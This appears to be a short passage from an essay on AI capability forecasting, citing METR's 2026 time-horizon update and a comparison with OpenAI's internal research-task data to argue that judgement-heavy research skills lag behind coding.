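The newest results suggest that the components of capability don't all improve together. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse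 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data on work inside companies supports the same conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. The comparison covers only four months at one company. But a forecaster who wants to date an intelligence explosion needs to know how good AI is at research, and part of research is choosing what to test, which an index of checkable tasks can't measure.
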